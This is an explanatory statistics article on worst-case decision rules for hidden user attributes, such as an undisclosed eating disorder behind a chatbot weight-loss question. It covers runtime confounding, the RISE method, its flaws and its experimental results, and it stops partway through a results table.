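# Worst-case decision rules for hidden user attributes, and their use in auditing AI systems

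## What goes wrong when a decision depends on something about the person that cannot be seen?

A worst-case decision rule is a way of choosing an action for a person when the best action depends on a fact that the decision-maker cannot see or may not use. It compares actions by their results in or near the least favourable hidden case, rather than by their average results, as an ordinary rule does. The idea comes from statistics, where the usual examples are a doctor who must treat a patient before a laboratory result arrives and an agency that must assign places on a training scheme without regard to age. The same problem arises with chatbots. Two users might ask in the same words how to lose weight fast, when one has an eating disorder and does not mention it. A plan for eating less may help the user without the disorder but make the other user's illness worse.

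Users who are ill often do not reveal it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safer for Whom?* that people with eating disorders may experience restriction as progress towards a personal goal, so they can ask for weight-loss advice without recognising that the goal is harmful. Others know they are ill but do not say so. They may fear judgement or want approval for behaviour that sabotages their recovery, and some give misleading information to stay anonymous. A clinic would take a history, but Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Food Noise & False Safety* that a chatbot makes no explicit assessment of the user's past or present health. Wang and colleagues argue against refusing every question about food or exercise, because this would treat ordinary concerns as symptoms and deny most people useful guidance.

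### People, actions and outcomes

The visible information $X$ consists of the message, the conversation so far, and whatever the user's profile contains. The hidden attribute $S$ is here 1 for a user with an eating disorder and 0 for a user without one. The action $A$ is either $-1$ or $1$. The outcome $Y$ is, say, a score of the user's health some months later, where higher values are better.

Each user also has two potential outcomes. $Y(1)$ is what would happen to the user after action $1$, and $Y(-1)$ is what would happen after action $-1$. Only one of them occurs, so nobody can determine the effect of an action from a single case.

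A decision rule $d$ is a function that assigns an action to each value of $X$. Since $S$ is not an input, two users with the same $X$ get the same action even if they differ in $S$. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's description of how its chatbot Claude should behave, makes the same point about chatbots. Because many people send Claude the same message, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", and the document recommends imagining 1,000 different users behind a message before choosing a reply. Its example concerns the hidden intentions of people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, but the exercise applies equally well to a hidden illness.

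$X$ may contain hints about $S$. For example, the questions that Wang and colleagues collected from an eating-disorder forum often contain that community's jargon, and a good rule would use it. Problems arise from the uncertainty about $S$ that remains after the rule has used all the information in $X$.

Tan, Qi and colleagues (2022) give a minimal example of the problem in *RISE*, which is also their name for a method of learning worst-case rules from past data. $X$ is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half the people at each value of $X$ have $S=1$. The entries are expected outcomes, $E(Y \mid X, S, A)$, meaning the average of $Y$ among people with the given $X$, $S$ and $A$.

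| | $X \le 0.5$, $S=0$ | $X \le 0.5$, $S=1$ | $X > 0.5$, $S=0$ | $X > 0.5$, $S=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A=-1$ | 11 | 13 | 5 | 27 |
| $A=1$ | 30 | 0 | 15 | 13 |

For $X \le 0.5$, one can read action 1 as a direct answer to the weight-loss question and action $-1$ as a cautious one. The direct answer works very well for healthy users (30) and very badly for ill ones (0), while the cautious answer is middling for both. This reading is only an illustration, since Tan and colleagues made up the numbers for a simulation and nobody has measured them on chatbot users. For $X > 0.5$, action $-1$ is the risky choice, with 27 for one group and 5 for the other, and action 1 gives the two groups similar results.

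A decision-maker who could see $S$ would pick the better action in each column, for an average of $(30+13+15+27)/4 = 21.25$. No rule that uses $X$ alone can average more than 15.5, so some loss is unavoidable. Two other things can go wrong, and they need different remedies.

### Leaving the attribute out of the analysis

Suppose an analyst has past data on $X$, $A$ and $Y$, and wants a rule that will have only $X$ to work with. The obvious course is to drop $S$ altogether and pick the action that did better on average among similar people. This is the naive rule:

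$$d_{\text{naive}}(X) = \text{the action } a \text{ with the larger } E(Y \mid X, A=a).$$

Past data can mislead when $S$ is a confounder, a variable that influenced both which action people received and how they fared. Suppose human advisers wrote the past replies and could often tell who was ill. They gave the direct answer to nine in ten healthy users and one in ten ill users. Among the people who received a direct answer, 90% are healthy, and the average outcome is $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27$. A rule that cannot see who is ill, and gives the direct answer to everyone with $X \le 0.5$, would achieve only $0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 0 = 15$. The data make the direct answer look nearly twice as good as it is because the advisers rarely gave it to the people it would have hurt.

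Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, named this situation and derived the size of the error. Runtime confounding means that past data contain the confounder but the rule must do without it when someone puts it to use. For an attribute with separate values, their formula for the bias at a given $x$ and action $a$ becomes

$$b_a(x) = \sum_s E(Y \mid x, s, a)\,\big[P(S=s \mid x, a) - P(S=s \mid x)\big].$$

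The bracket compares how common each value of $S$ is among those who received the action with how common it is among everyone with that $x$. In the example, the bias for the direct answer is $30 \times (0.9-0.5) + 0 \times (0.1-0.5) = 12$, which is the gap between 27 and 15. The bias for the cautious answer is only 0.8, because that answer gives both groups about the same outcome. A confounder creates bias when it affects both the action and the outcome, since the formula multiplies the two effects.

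In this half of the table the bias exaggerates the case for the direct answer without changing the choice. It can also reverse a choice. For $X > 0.5$, let past decision-makers have given action $-1$ to nine in ten people with $S=0$ and to one in ten with $S=1$, which is roughly the worst they could do. The naive averages come out at 7.2 for action $-1$ and 13.2 for action 1, though the true averages over everyone are 16 and 14. (As it happens, the mistaken choice is kinder to the group that fares worse. That is luck.)

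Guessing $S$ from $X$ and using the guess as an input does not remove the bias, as Coston and colleagues observe, because a guess computed from $X$ adds no information to $X$.

What does work is to use $S$ while learning and then average it out:

$$E\{Y(a) \mid X\} = E_{S \mid X}\big[E(Y \mid X, S, A=a)\big].$$

The inner average is taken separately for each value of $S$. The outer one combines these averages, weighting each value of $S$ by how common it is among everyone with that $X$, rather than by how often past decision-makers chose action $a$ for people with that value. In practice, one fits a model of $Y$ on $X$ and $S$ among those who received action $a$, then regresses its predictions on $X$ alone across the whole data set. Coston and colleagues also model how past decision-makers chose their actions. The extra error from the first step then depends on the product of the two models'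 errors, so a good model of the past choices can make up for a mediocre model of the outcomes.

The equation holds only under three assumptions, which are standard in causal inference.

Consistency means that the outcome recorded for someone who received action $a$ is that person's $Y(a)$. This requires each action label to stand for one thing. If "direct answer" covers both a balanced meal plan and a crash diet, it is unclear what $Y(1)$ refers to.

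Positivity means that people of every kind, as described by $X$ and $S$ together, had some chance of receiving each action: $0 < P(A=1 \mid X, S) < 1$. If the advisers had never given an ill user a direct answer, the data would include no observations for the cell that contains the 0, and collecting more of the same data would not add any.

Unconfoundedness requires that, among people with the same $X$ and the same $S$, the action someone received was independent of how they would have fared under either action. It fails if the advisers also responded to something missing from the data, such as how distressed the user sounded. Data on $X$, $S$, $A$ and $Y$ cannot show whether it holds, so any argument for it has to rely on knowledge of how the advisers made their decisions.

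Tan and colleagues also assume that the last assumption would fail with $X$ alone, so $S$ is a confounder. Their small table is an exception. In the simulation behind it, a coin toss decides each person's action, so $S$ has no influence on $A$ and the naive average equals the correct one. Any harm that a rule does in that table therefore comes from something other than confounding.

### Averaging correctly and still harming a group

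Once the averages are right, the usual next step is to pick the action with the higher one. This gives the mean-optimal rule:

$$d_{\text{mean}}(X) = \operatorname{sgn}\big(E_{S \mid X}[E(Y \mid X,S,A=1)] - E_{S \mid X}[E(Y \mid X,S,A=-1)]\big),$$

where sgn turns a positive difference into action 1 and a negative one into action $-1$. For $X \le 0.5$ the direct answer averages 15 and the cautious one 12, so everybody gets the direct answer. For $X > 0.5$ the averages are 14 for action 1 and 16 for action $-1$, so everybody gets action $-1$. The overall average is 15.5, the best that any rule without access to $S$ can do.

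Ill users in the first half get an expected outcome of 0, when the other action would have given them 13. In the second half, people with $S=0$ get 5, when the other action would have given them 15. The rule does great harm to one group in each half because the other group's gains outweigh it. This happens even though the analyst has enough data and has estimated everything perfectly, without bias. Tan and colleagues propose choosing, for each $X$, the action with the highest expected outcome for its worst-off hidden group, which reverses both choices.

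The table splits the groups evenly, which makes the problem look milder than it is in most real cases. Let $p$ be the share of ill users among those with $X \le 0.5$. The direct answer then averages $30(1-p)$ and the cautious one $11 + 2p$, and the two are equal at $p = 19/32$, or about 59%. The mean-optimal rule therefore gives the direct answer until well over half of these users are ill. The mean gives a smaller group's bad outcome less weight, so if one in twenty is ill, the direct answer averages 28.5 and the cautious one 11.1.

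Averaging over users can protect a small group, but only if the possible harm is enormous compared with what everyone else stands to gain. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others, and to help with other tasks even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to the rest is high. This amounts to averaging over outcomes with very unequal stakes. Weight-loss advice would rarely involve enough harm for the average to favour caution. If one user in a thousand is ill and each healthy user gains 19 points from the direct answer, the ill user's outcome under that answer would have to fall from 0 to about $-19{,}000$ before it did.

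The mean-optimal rule may still be right. Each healthy user loses those 19 points under caution, and Anthropic warns that an unhelpful reply is never automatically the safe one. Someone who cares only about the total has no reason to give up the direct answer. People who object to the rule think a decision-maker owes something to the person who fares worst, and better statistics will not settle whether they are right.

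### Why the attribute is missing, and what the data contain

Sometimes $S$ becomes available too late to inform the decision. Blood lactate is an important sign of how severe sepsis is, but the laboratory may report it only after doctors have had to decide on treatment. Tan and colleagues include sepsis among their applications. Coston and colleagues describe a child-abuse hotline where the system records the call, but existing software cannot analyse the speech in time for the worker who must decide whether to investigate. Cost can also make $S$ unavailable, as when a hospital has detailed histories for past patients but only a few measurements for the current one.

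In other cases $S$ is available but its use is prohibited. Race, sex and income are the usual examples, and Tan and colleagues treat age this way in a job-training programme. Privacy rules can also prevent a company that trained its model on customer profiles from consulting those profiles when it makes a recommendation.

The user with an eating disorder belongs to neither group. The chatbot is allowed to consider the illness, but the user never disclosed it and no test result will reveal it later. Disclosure would change the reply. In the three models that Wang and colleagues tested, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points when the user's profile mentioned the disorder.

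For these reasons, a rule has to work without $S$. What an analyst can learn about such a rule depends instead on what the past data contain.

| State of knowledge about $S$ | What the analyst has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded with outcomes | $X$, $S$, $A$ and $Y$ for the same people | Hospital records to which the late lactate result was added afterwards |
| Known only through a proxy or a separate sample | $X$, $A$ and $Y$, plus a guess at $S$ or a survey of $S$ in other people | Chat logs, plus a clinic's estimate of how many people who ask such questions are ill |
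| Never recorded | $X$, $A$ and $Y$ only | Chat logs and later complaints |

If the three assumptions hold and $S$ is recorded alongside the outcomes, the analyst can estimate every cell of the four-column table, but not if $S$ is recorded only in a separate sample. Suppose chat logs show that direct answers average 15 for users with $X \le 0.5$, and a survey shows that half of those users are ill. The average outcome could be 30 for the healthy and 0 for the ill, or 15 for both. The direct answer is disastrous for the ill in the first case, but in the second it is harmless and beats the cautious answer for both groups. If nobody recorded $S$, the analyst does not even know what share of users are ill.

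The reason an attribute is hidden when a decision is made does not determine whether it is ever recorded. A late laboratory result is normally added to the file. A prohibited attribute may or may not be in the file, depending on whether the law forbids collecting it or only using it. An undisclosed illness is usually absent, but researchers could record $S$ for a sample of users by asking them to share their medical records along with their conversations.

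Even then, the data may describe the wrong people. Volunteers who share their medical records are unlikely to be typical users, and patients at a clinic are even less likely to be. In *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026) use past data from one population to inform decisions about another, in which only $X$ is available. They must also assume that people with the same $X$ have the same chances of each outcome under each action in both populations, and that every value of $X$ in the new population also occurs in the old one. Clinic data would violate the first assumption if patients who send a given message are sicker than other users who send it.

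RISE covers only the first row of the table of states. The finished rule does not use $S$, but the training data must record $S$, the action and the outcome for each person. Tan and colleagues suggest extending RISE to cases with further, unmeasured confounders, provided that the average outcomes can be identified in some other way, such as with an instrumental variable (a factor that shifts which action people receive and affects the outcome in no other way). That would help when the data omit the distress in the user's voice, but not when they omit $S$, because finding the worst case over $S$ requires an expected outcome for each of its values. A chatbot developer who stores messages, replies and complaints has $X$, $A$ and a rough version of $Y$ but not $S$, and so cannot train such a rule until someone finds out which of those users were ill.

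## How does a rule that maximises the worst hidden case work?

Suppose the developer has now found out which past users were ill, so the data record $X$, $S$, $A$ and $Y$ for each of them. Tan and colleagues then look for the rule

$$d^* \in \arg\max_{d}\; E_X\Big[\,G_{S\mid X}\big\{E(Y \mid X, S, A=d(X))\big\}\Big].$$

The formula's inner expectation is one cell of the four-column table, in the row for the action the rule assigns. At a fixed $X$, each value of $S$ gives one such number, and $G$ turns these numbers into a single score. The outer expectation averages the scores over everyone's visible information.

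If $G$ is the average over $S$, this is the mean-optimal rule. Tan and colleagues also mention the variance and the conditional value at risk (the average among the worst-off fraction), but they develop only two other choices. When $S$ has separate values, such as ill and healthy, $G$ is the infimum, which for a finite list is the smallest number. When $S$ is continuous, like a blood measurement, $G$ is a low quantile.

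Nothing ties the action at one value of $X$ to the action at another, so one can choose separately at each $X$. For the infimum this means

$$d^*(X) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\inf_{s} E(Y \mid X, s, A=1) - \inf_{s} E(Y \mid X, s, A=-1)\Big).$$

In the running example, the choice takes four comparisons.

| | Smallest cell, $A=-1$ | Smallest cell, $A=1$ | Infimum-optimal action | Mean-optimal action |
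|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X \le 0.5$ | 11 | 0 | $-1$ | $1$ |
| $X > 0.5$ | 5 | 13 | $1$ | $-1$ |

The infimum-optimal rule scores $(11+13)/2 = 12$ on its own objective, compared with $(0+5)/2 = 2.5$ for the mean-optimal rule. Switching from the mean-optimal rule to the infimum-optimal rule lowers the overall average from 15.5 to $(11+13+15+13)/4 = 13$. For $X \le 0.5$, ill users gain 13 points from the switch to the cautious answer and healthy users lose 19. For $X > 0.5$, one group gains 10 and the other loses 14.

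This calculation doesn't use the share of users who are ill, so the infimum-optimal rule withholds the direct answer even if only one in a thousand of the users with $X \le 0.5$ is ill. In that case, withholding it lowers the average outcome for these users from about 30 to 11.

Tan and colleagues consider only rules that give everyone with the same $X$ the same action. Assigning actions by lottery would do slightly better. If one user in sixteen with $X \le 0.5$ got the direct answer at random, healthy and ill users would both have an expected outcome of about 12.2, compared with 11 for healthy users when everyone gets the cautious answer. For $X > 0.5$, the best mixture gives action 1 to eleven people in twelve, and both groups expect about 14.2. The objective and the overall average both rise to about 13.2. The guarantee holds only before the draw, because ill users who get the direct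 answer still have an expected outcome of 0.

### A low quantile for a continuous attribute

Let $S$ now be the severity of the illness, from 0 to 1. The formula behind the table gives $30-30S$ for the direct answer and $11+2S$ for the cautious one when $X \le 0.5$. At a fixed $X$ and action, the expected outcome varies from person to person only because $S$ does. Its distribution function over people with that $X$ is $F$, and the quantile at level $\tau$ is

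$$Q^{\tau}_{S\mid X} = \inf\{t : F(t) \ge \tau\}.$$

Tan and colleagues set $\tau = 0.25$ in their main analyses, so a quarter of people have an expected outcome at or below the score. If severity $S$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the direct answer scores 7.5 (its value at $S=0.75$) and the cautious answer scores 11.5 (its value at $S=0.25$). The quantile-optimal rule therefore gives the cautious answer.

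A minimum over a continuous attribute would depend on the attribute's most extreme value, where the data contain hardly any users. A quantile depends on a better-populated part of the range, but it doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. If one user in twenty is severely ill and the rest are healthy, the quantile for the direct answer is 30, whatever happens to the ill users.

The action can therefore depend on how an analyst codes the attribute. If the analyst records illness as yes or no, the method uses the infimum and everyone gets the cautious answer. If the analyst instead records the same illness as a severity score, which is near zero for nineteen users in twenty, the method uses the quantile and everyone gets the direct answer. Setting $\tau$ below the share of users who are at risk would restore the protection, but the analyst would then have to estimate a tail that contains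 few people.

### Turning the choice into a classification problem

The objective jumps whenever the rule switches someone's action, so Tan and colleagues turn the problem into one that ordinary classification software can handle instead of maximising the objective directly. The score of action 1 at $x$ is $g_1(x)$, and the score of action $-1$ is $g_2(x)$.

Since the rule assigns one of two actions, its score at $x$ is

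$$\mathbb{1}\{d(x)=1\}\,g_1(x) + \mathbb{1}\{d(x)=-1\}\,g_2(x) = g_2(x) + \mathbb{1}\{d(x)=1\}\,\big[g_1(x)-g_2(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The term $g_2(x)$ on the right is the same for every rule. Maximising the objective is therefore equivalent to maximising the average of $\mathbb{1}\{d(X)=1\}[g_1(X)-g_2(X)]$, which is their first proposition.

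For the second, let $\Delta = g_1(x)-g_2(x)$. Checking the four combinations of the sign of $\Delta$ and the value of $d(x)$ confirms that

$$\mathbb{1}\{d(x)=1\}\,\Delta = \max(\Delta, 0) - |\Delta|\,\mathbb{1}\{d(x) \ne \operatorname{sgn}\Delta\}.$$

The first term on the right again does not depend on the rule, and the rest is a weighted count of mistakes. Each person has a correct label, $\operatorname{sgn}\{g_1(x)-g_2(x)\}$, and a wrong label adds $|g_1(x)-g_2(x)|$ to the count. The best rule is the classifier with the smallest weighted count.

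In the running example, people with $X \le 0.5$ have label $-1$ and weight 11, and people with $X > 0.5$ have label 1 and weight 8. The mean-optimal rule gets both labels wrong, which lowers its average score by $(11+8)/2 = 9.5$, from the best possible 12 to 2.5.

The weights matter when the classifier cannot get every label right. If a hospital requires one action for everybody, the larger weight determines the action, so everyone gets action $-1$. That rule scores 8, against 6.5 for giving everyone action 1. If the classifier is flexible enough to fit any boundary and has plenty of data, only the signs matter.

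The reformulated objective, a count of mistakes, still jumps as the original does. The reformulation helps in practice because standard classifiers replace the count with a smooth penalty. Tan and colleagues use cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct label a low probability.

### The algorithm

The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Fit two outcome models that predict $Y$ from $X$ and $S$, one on the people who received action 1 and the other on those who received action $-1$.
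2. Score both actions for each person. If $S$ is discrete, insert every possible value of $S$ into each model, keep the person's $X$ fixed, and take the smallest prediction. If $S$ is continuous, take the model's predictions for the people who received action 1, each at their own recorded $S$, and fit a quantile regression of these predictions on $X$ alone. Do the same for the people who received action $-1$.
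3. Subtract the two scores. The sign of the difference is the person's label and its size is the weight.
4. Train a classifier on these labels and weights, with $X$ as its only input.

Quantile regression penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. For a prediction $q$ and a value $y$, the penalty is $\tau(y-q)$ if the prediction is too low and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ if it is too high. At $\tau = 0.25$, the penalty for an overestimate is three times that for an underestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is one with a quarter of the values below it.

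Tan and colleagues use neural networks throughout, but any regression method and any classifier that accepts weights would work. The fourth step is optional, since the scores depend on $x$ alone and one could compute both for a new person and pick the larger. A separate classifier is still useful because it smooths out noise in the scores, and because an organisation may want a simple rule that staff can inspect, such as a short decision tree.

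With several discrete attributes, the minimum in step 2 runs over every combination of their values. In the sepsis application, Tan and colleagues split blood lactate at 2 mmol/L and an organ failure score at 6, which gives four combinations. The method needs no change for several continuous attributes, since the quantile regression uses only the predictions and $X$. For a mixture of the two types, Tan and colleagues suggest taking the minimum over the discrete attributes first and then the quantile over the continuous ones.

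### Who counts as vulnerable

Tan and colleagues also report how each rule treats "vulnerable" people, a group that their method defines. At each $X$, take the action with the lower score, which is the one that the infimum-optimal rule rejects. The vulnerable are those whose value of $S$ gives the smallest expected outcome under that rejected action. (The conference paper writes the smallest outcome itself where it needs the group that has it. The earlier workshop version by Tan and colleagues states the definition correctly.)

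In the running example, the vulnerable are the people with $S=1$ when $X \le 0.5$ and the people with $S=0$ when $X > 0.5$, so they are not a fixed group such as "the ill". Their average outcome is $(0+5)/2 = 2.5$ under the mean-optimal rule and $(13+15)/2 = 14$ under the infimum-optimal one. The 14 is higher than the objective of 12 because switching rules changes who is worst off. Once everyone with $X \le 0.5$ gets the cautious answer, the healthy users among them fare worst, with 11, and the definition does not count them as vulnerable.

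The definition also guarantees that the infimum-optimal rule does well by this measure. Let $s^*$ be the vulnerable value at some $X$. The outcome for $s^*$ under the rejected action is that action's smallest cell, which is lower than the chosen action's smallest cell. The outcome for $s^*$ under the chosen action is at least as high as the chosen action's smallest cell, so $s^*$ does better under the chosen action. With accurate estimates, no other rule can therefore give the vulnerable a better average. A high average for them shows that the estimation worked, but it is not separate evidence that the rule is good.

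For a continuous attribute, the vulnerable are the people whose expected outcome under the rejected action is at or below the quantile, and the guarantee fails. Suppose one action gives 5 to a quarter of the people and 10 to the rest. The other gives 0 to nearly all of that quarter (24% of the total) and 6 to everyone else. The quantiles at $\tau = 0.25$ are 5 and 6, so the rule picks the second action, and the average outcome among the vulnerable falls from 5 to 0.24.

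### Cells with few people, or none

The minimum in step 2 covers every value that $S$ can take in the population, including values that cannot occur at the given $X$. Suppose $S$ records whether a user is pregnant, and the message comes from a man asking about his prostate medication. The algorithm still inserts "pregnant" into the outcome model. The data contain no such person, so the model extrapolates a number from pregnant women who asked other questions. If that number is low enough, it will determine what advice men get.

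The positivity assumption does not prevent this, because it concerns only combinations of $X$ and $S$ that occur. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, many of them impossible or nearly so. The two simulations by Tan and colleagues do not test the problem either. In the first, half the people at every $X$ have $S=1$. In the second, the share varies with $X$ but stays between about 8% and 91%.

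One fix is to take the minimum only over values of $S$ whose estimated probability $P(S=s \mid X=x)$ exceeds some small threshold. The analyst can estimate this probability because the training data include $S$, but then has to justify the threshold. The quantile does not need this fix in principle, because its definition uses only the values of $S$ that people with that $X$ have.

Cells that do occur can still be small, and then the minimum is biased downward. If an action gives every hidden group exactly 12, and each group's estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2, the smallest estimate will average 10.9 with two groups, 9.9 with four and 8.5 with sixteen. The bias is much smaller for an action with one clearly worst group, because the same group nearly always has the lowest estimate. The rule therefore underrates actions most when they give all groups similar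 outcomes, and these are often the actions it is supposed to find. It also underrates actions that past decision-makers rarely took, because the estimates for those actions are noisier.

Econometricians face the same bias when they estimate an upper bound as the minimum of several curves. *Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) proposes adding a multiple of each estimate's standard error before taking the minimum. An imprecise estimate then has to be much lower than the others to determine the result. In a worst-case rule, this correction would raise the estimates for the smallest groups most and make those groups less likely to influence the action. Someone who adopted the rule to protect small groups might prefer to accept the bias or collect more data on those groups.

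Estimating how well a finished rule performs on average is easier than choosing the right action at each $X$. Semenova (2023), in *Aggregated Intersection Bounds and Aggregated Minimax Values*, studies averages over $X$ of the smallest of several regression functions, and the infimum objective of a fixed rule has this form. Her method uses one part of the data to guess which function is smallest at each $X$, and another part to average an unbiased signal of that function. For a rule $d$ and a hidden value $s$, such a signal is

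$$\mu(X,s) + \frac{\mathbb{1}\{S=s,\,A=d(X)\}}{P(S=s,\,A=d(X) \mid X)}\,\big(Y-\mu(X,s)\big), \qquad \mu(X,s) = E(Y \mid X, S=s, A=d(X)).$$

The second term uses actual outcomes to correct errors in the model. Wrong guesses about which value of $S$ is worst barely affect the average, because they happen mostly where two values are almost equally bad. Semenova assumes that the worst value is unique at almost every $X$, so the result does not cover attributes that make no difference for some people. The fraction also requires every combination of $s$ and $d(X)$ to have some chance of occurring, which excludes cases such as a pregnant man.

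### The quantile step uses the wrong people

The objective uses a quantile over $S$ given $X$, meaning a quantile among everyone with the same visible information. But step 2 of the algorithm fits each action's quantile regression only on the people who received that action, so it estimates a quantile over $S$ given both $X$ and $A$. Tan's dissertation, *Causal Inference under Data Restrictions* (2022), which includes this work, describes the step in the same way.

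The two quantities are equal if $S$ had no influence on who received which action among people with the same $X$, as in a randomised trial. They can differ whenever $S$ is a confounder, which the method assumes. Including $S$ in the outcome models in step 1 removes the confounding, but the quantile step can bring it back.

The effect can be large enough to reverse the choice. In the severity example, suppose $S$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the advisers gave the direct answer with probability $1-S$, so sicker users got it less often. Three quarters of the users who received the direct answer have a severity below 0.5, so its fitted quantile is $30 - 30 \times 0.5 = 15$. Three quarters of those who received the cautious answer have a severity above 0.5, so its fitted quantile is $11 + 2 \times 0.5 = 12$.

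| | Quantile among everyone with $X \le 0.5$ | Quantile among recipients only |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer | 11.5 | 12 |
| Direct answer | 7.5 | 15 |

The algorithm would give everyone the direct answer, although the cautious one scores 4 points higher on the objective. More data would not help, because every model in the calculation is already correct. The algorithm makes the same mistake with quantiles that the naive rule makes with averages.

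Most of the tests by Tan and colleagues could not have revealed the problem. A coin toss assigns the actions in their first simulation, the job-training and HIV data come from randomised experiments, and the sepsis application has discrete attributes, so it uses the infimum instead of the quantile step. Only the continuous version of their second simulation combines the quantile step with actions that depend on $S$. The dependence is mild, since moving $S$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of receiving action 1 by about 0.55.

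The fix is to use both outcome models to predict both outcomes for everyone in the data, at their own $X$ and $S$, and then fit each quantile regression on the whole data set. In the example, this gives 7.5 and 11.5. Coston and colleagues use the same procedure for averages, except that here the second stage is a quantile regression. They also fit the two stages on different parts of the data, which is useful here too. An overfitted outcome model will reproduce some of the random noise in each person's outcome, and that noise would then appear in the quantile regression as an effect of $S$.

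Alternatively, one can keep the separate regressions and weight each person by $1/P(A=a \mid X,S)$, the inverse of the chance that someone like them would get the action they received. Barnatchez and colleagues prove that such weights correct a quantile regression under runtime confounding, with a further factor needed if the rule will serve a different population. In the example, a user with severity 0.9 who received the direct answer would count ten times as much as one with severity 0. Both repairs rely on the few very ill users who got the direct answer. The first uses them to train the outcome model, and the second gives them large weights, which makes the result unstable.

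### Luck inside a cell

The objective compares expected outcomes, so the rule protects people against being in a cell with a low average, but it ignores how outcomes vary among people in the same cell, who share the same $X$ and $S$. For example, if one action gives every ill user 12, and another gives half of them 24 and the other half 0, the two actions have the same cell average and the same score.

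Differences in outcome that look like luck may come from an attribute that nobody recorded. Suppose the 13 that ill users get from the cautious answer is an average of 24 for those whose family helps them at meals and 2 for those who live alone. If $S$ records only the illness, the cautious answer scores 11. If $S$ also records who lives alone, the score falls to 2 or lower. Splitting a cell can never raise an action's score, because the lowest average among the new cells is never above the original cell's average. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both recorded the same attributes, and the better action may change as analysts record more.

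Other methods work with the distribution of the outcome itself. Fang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Fairness-Oriented Learning for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, maximise the average outcome while guaranteeing that a low quantile of the outcome stays above a chosen level. Barnatchez and colleagues also estimate quantiles of the outcome given $X$, but to predict a person's outcome rather than to choose an action. These quantiles mix the effect of $S$ with chance, so a low value does not show that a hidden group is at risk.

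When an outcome has only two values, its expected value is more informative than a quantile. In the sepsis application, $Y$ is 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies. At $\tau = 0.25$, the quantile of $Y$ is 1 whenever fewer than a quarter of patients die, so it cannot distinguish a survival rate of 80% from one of 99%. The expected outcome within a cell is the survival rate, so a rule that compares cells by expected outcome can distinguish the two.

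## What did the experiments with infimum- and quantile-optimal rules show?

Tan and colleagues compared RISE with four rules that aim for a high average outcome, using simulated populations and three real data sets. Two of the rules are naive and two are mean-optimal, and each pair has a neural-network version, built like RISE, and a tree version. The tree versions adapt Policytree, a program that looks for the decision tree with the best estimated average outcome, and also model how past decision-makers chose their actions.

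The experiments score every rule on three main measures: the objective that RISE maximises, the overall average outcome, and the average outcome among the "vulnerable", who would fare worst under the action that RISE rejects. For a discrete attribute, which rule scores best on each measure follows from the definitions if the estimates are accurate. The experiments can add evidence about how well the rules can be learned from limited data and how large the gains and losses are.

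### Two simulated populations

Tan and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times, with 8,000 training cases and 2,000 test cases. Example 1 is the four-column table with random noise added to the outcomes. Example 2 has six visible variables, and $S$ influences both the action and the outcome. These are the scores when $S$ has two values.

| Rule | Ex. 1 objective | Ex. 1 overall | Ex. 1 vulnerable | Ex. 2 objective | Ex. 2 overall | Ex. 2 vulnerable |
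|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive network | 7.03 | 14.3 | 7.92 | 7.79 | 19.4 | 11.4 |
| Mean-optimal network | 6.39 | 14.4 | 7.14 | 9.12 | 19.5 | 14.4 |
| Naive tree | 2.66 | 15.4 | 2.58 | 7.19 | 19.0 | 9.71 |
| Mean-optimal tree | 2.62 | 15.5 | 2.55 | 8.30 | 19.1 | 12.2 |
| RISE | 12.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 17.4 | 22.1 |

In Example 1 the right answers are known. RISE reaches its theoretical scores of 12, 13 and 14, and the mean-optimal tree comes very close to the 15.5 overall and 2.5 among the vulnerable that a true mean-optimal rule would get. The two networks do not come close to their theoretical scores. The mean-optimal network scored about the same as a rule that gives everyone action 1 whatever their $X$, which would get 6.5, 14.5 and 7.5.

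The reason may be the network's training labels. As Tan and colleagues describe the method, each person's label depends on that person's own $S$, so people with the same $X$ get contradictory labels and the network has to detect a modest majority. RISE gives everyone with the same $X$ the same label, which is much easier to learn. The tree is therefore the fairer comparison in this example. Compared with the network, RISE appears to lose 1.4 points overall and gain about 7 for the vulnerable. Compared with the tree, it loses 2.5 overall and gains more than 11 for the vulnerable. The earlier workshop paper by Tan and colleagues had no tree baselines and gave the network's 14.4 as the result for the mean-optimal rule.

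In Example 2, RISE raises the vulnerable group's average to 22.1, from 14.4 under the best rival, while the overall average falls from 19.5 to 17.4. Under the formula that generates the outcomes, action $-1$ has the better worst case at every value of all six visible variables, so the infimum-optimal rule is to give everyone action $-1$. A program can find this rule without learning which people need which action, so the six variables do not necessarily make this a harder test than Example 1.

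The vulnerable in Example 2 are always the people with $S=1$, who make up about 48% of the population. Tan and colleagues do not report the average for the people with $S=0$, but it can be calculated from the overall average and the vulnerable group's average. It is about 24 under the mean-optimal network and about 13 under RISE. The worse-off group therefore averages about 13 under RISE (people with $S=0$) and 14.4 under the network (people with $S=1$), so someone who judged a rule by the average of its worst-off group would prefer the network. RISE scores better on its own objective because that objective takes the worst case separately at each $X$. The network does worse for one group at some values of $X$ and for the other group elsewhere, so these losses partly cancel within each group's average.

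### Other quantiles and weaker assumptions

Tan and colleagues also ran Example 2 with a continuous $S$ and three quantile levels. The rival score in each cell is the best of the four rivals' scores.

| $\tau$ | Objective, RISE / rival | Overall, RISE / rival | Vulnerable, RISE / rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.8 / 8.88 | 16.9 / 18.0 | 20.9 / 10.6 |
| 0.25 | 14.1 / 11.1 | 17.0 / 18.1 | 20.3 / 12.2 |
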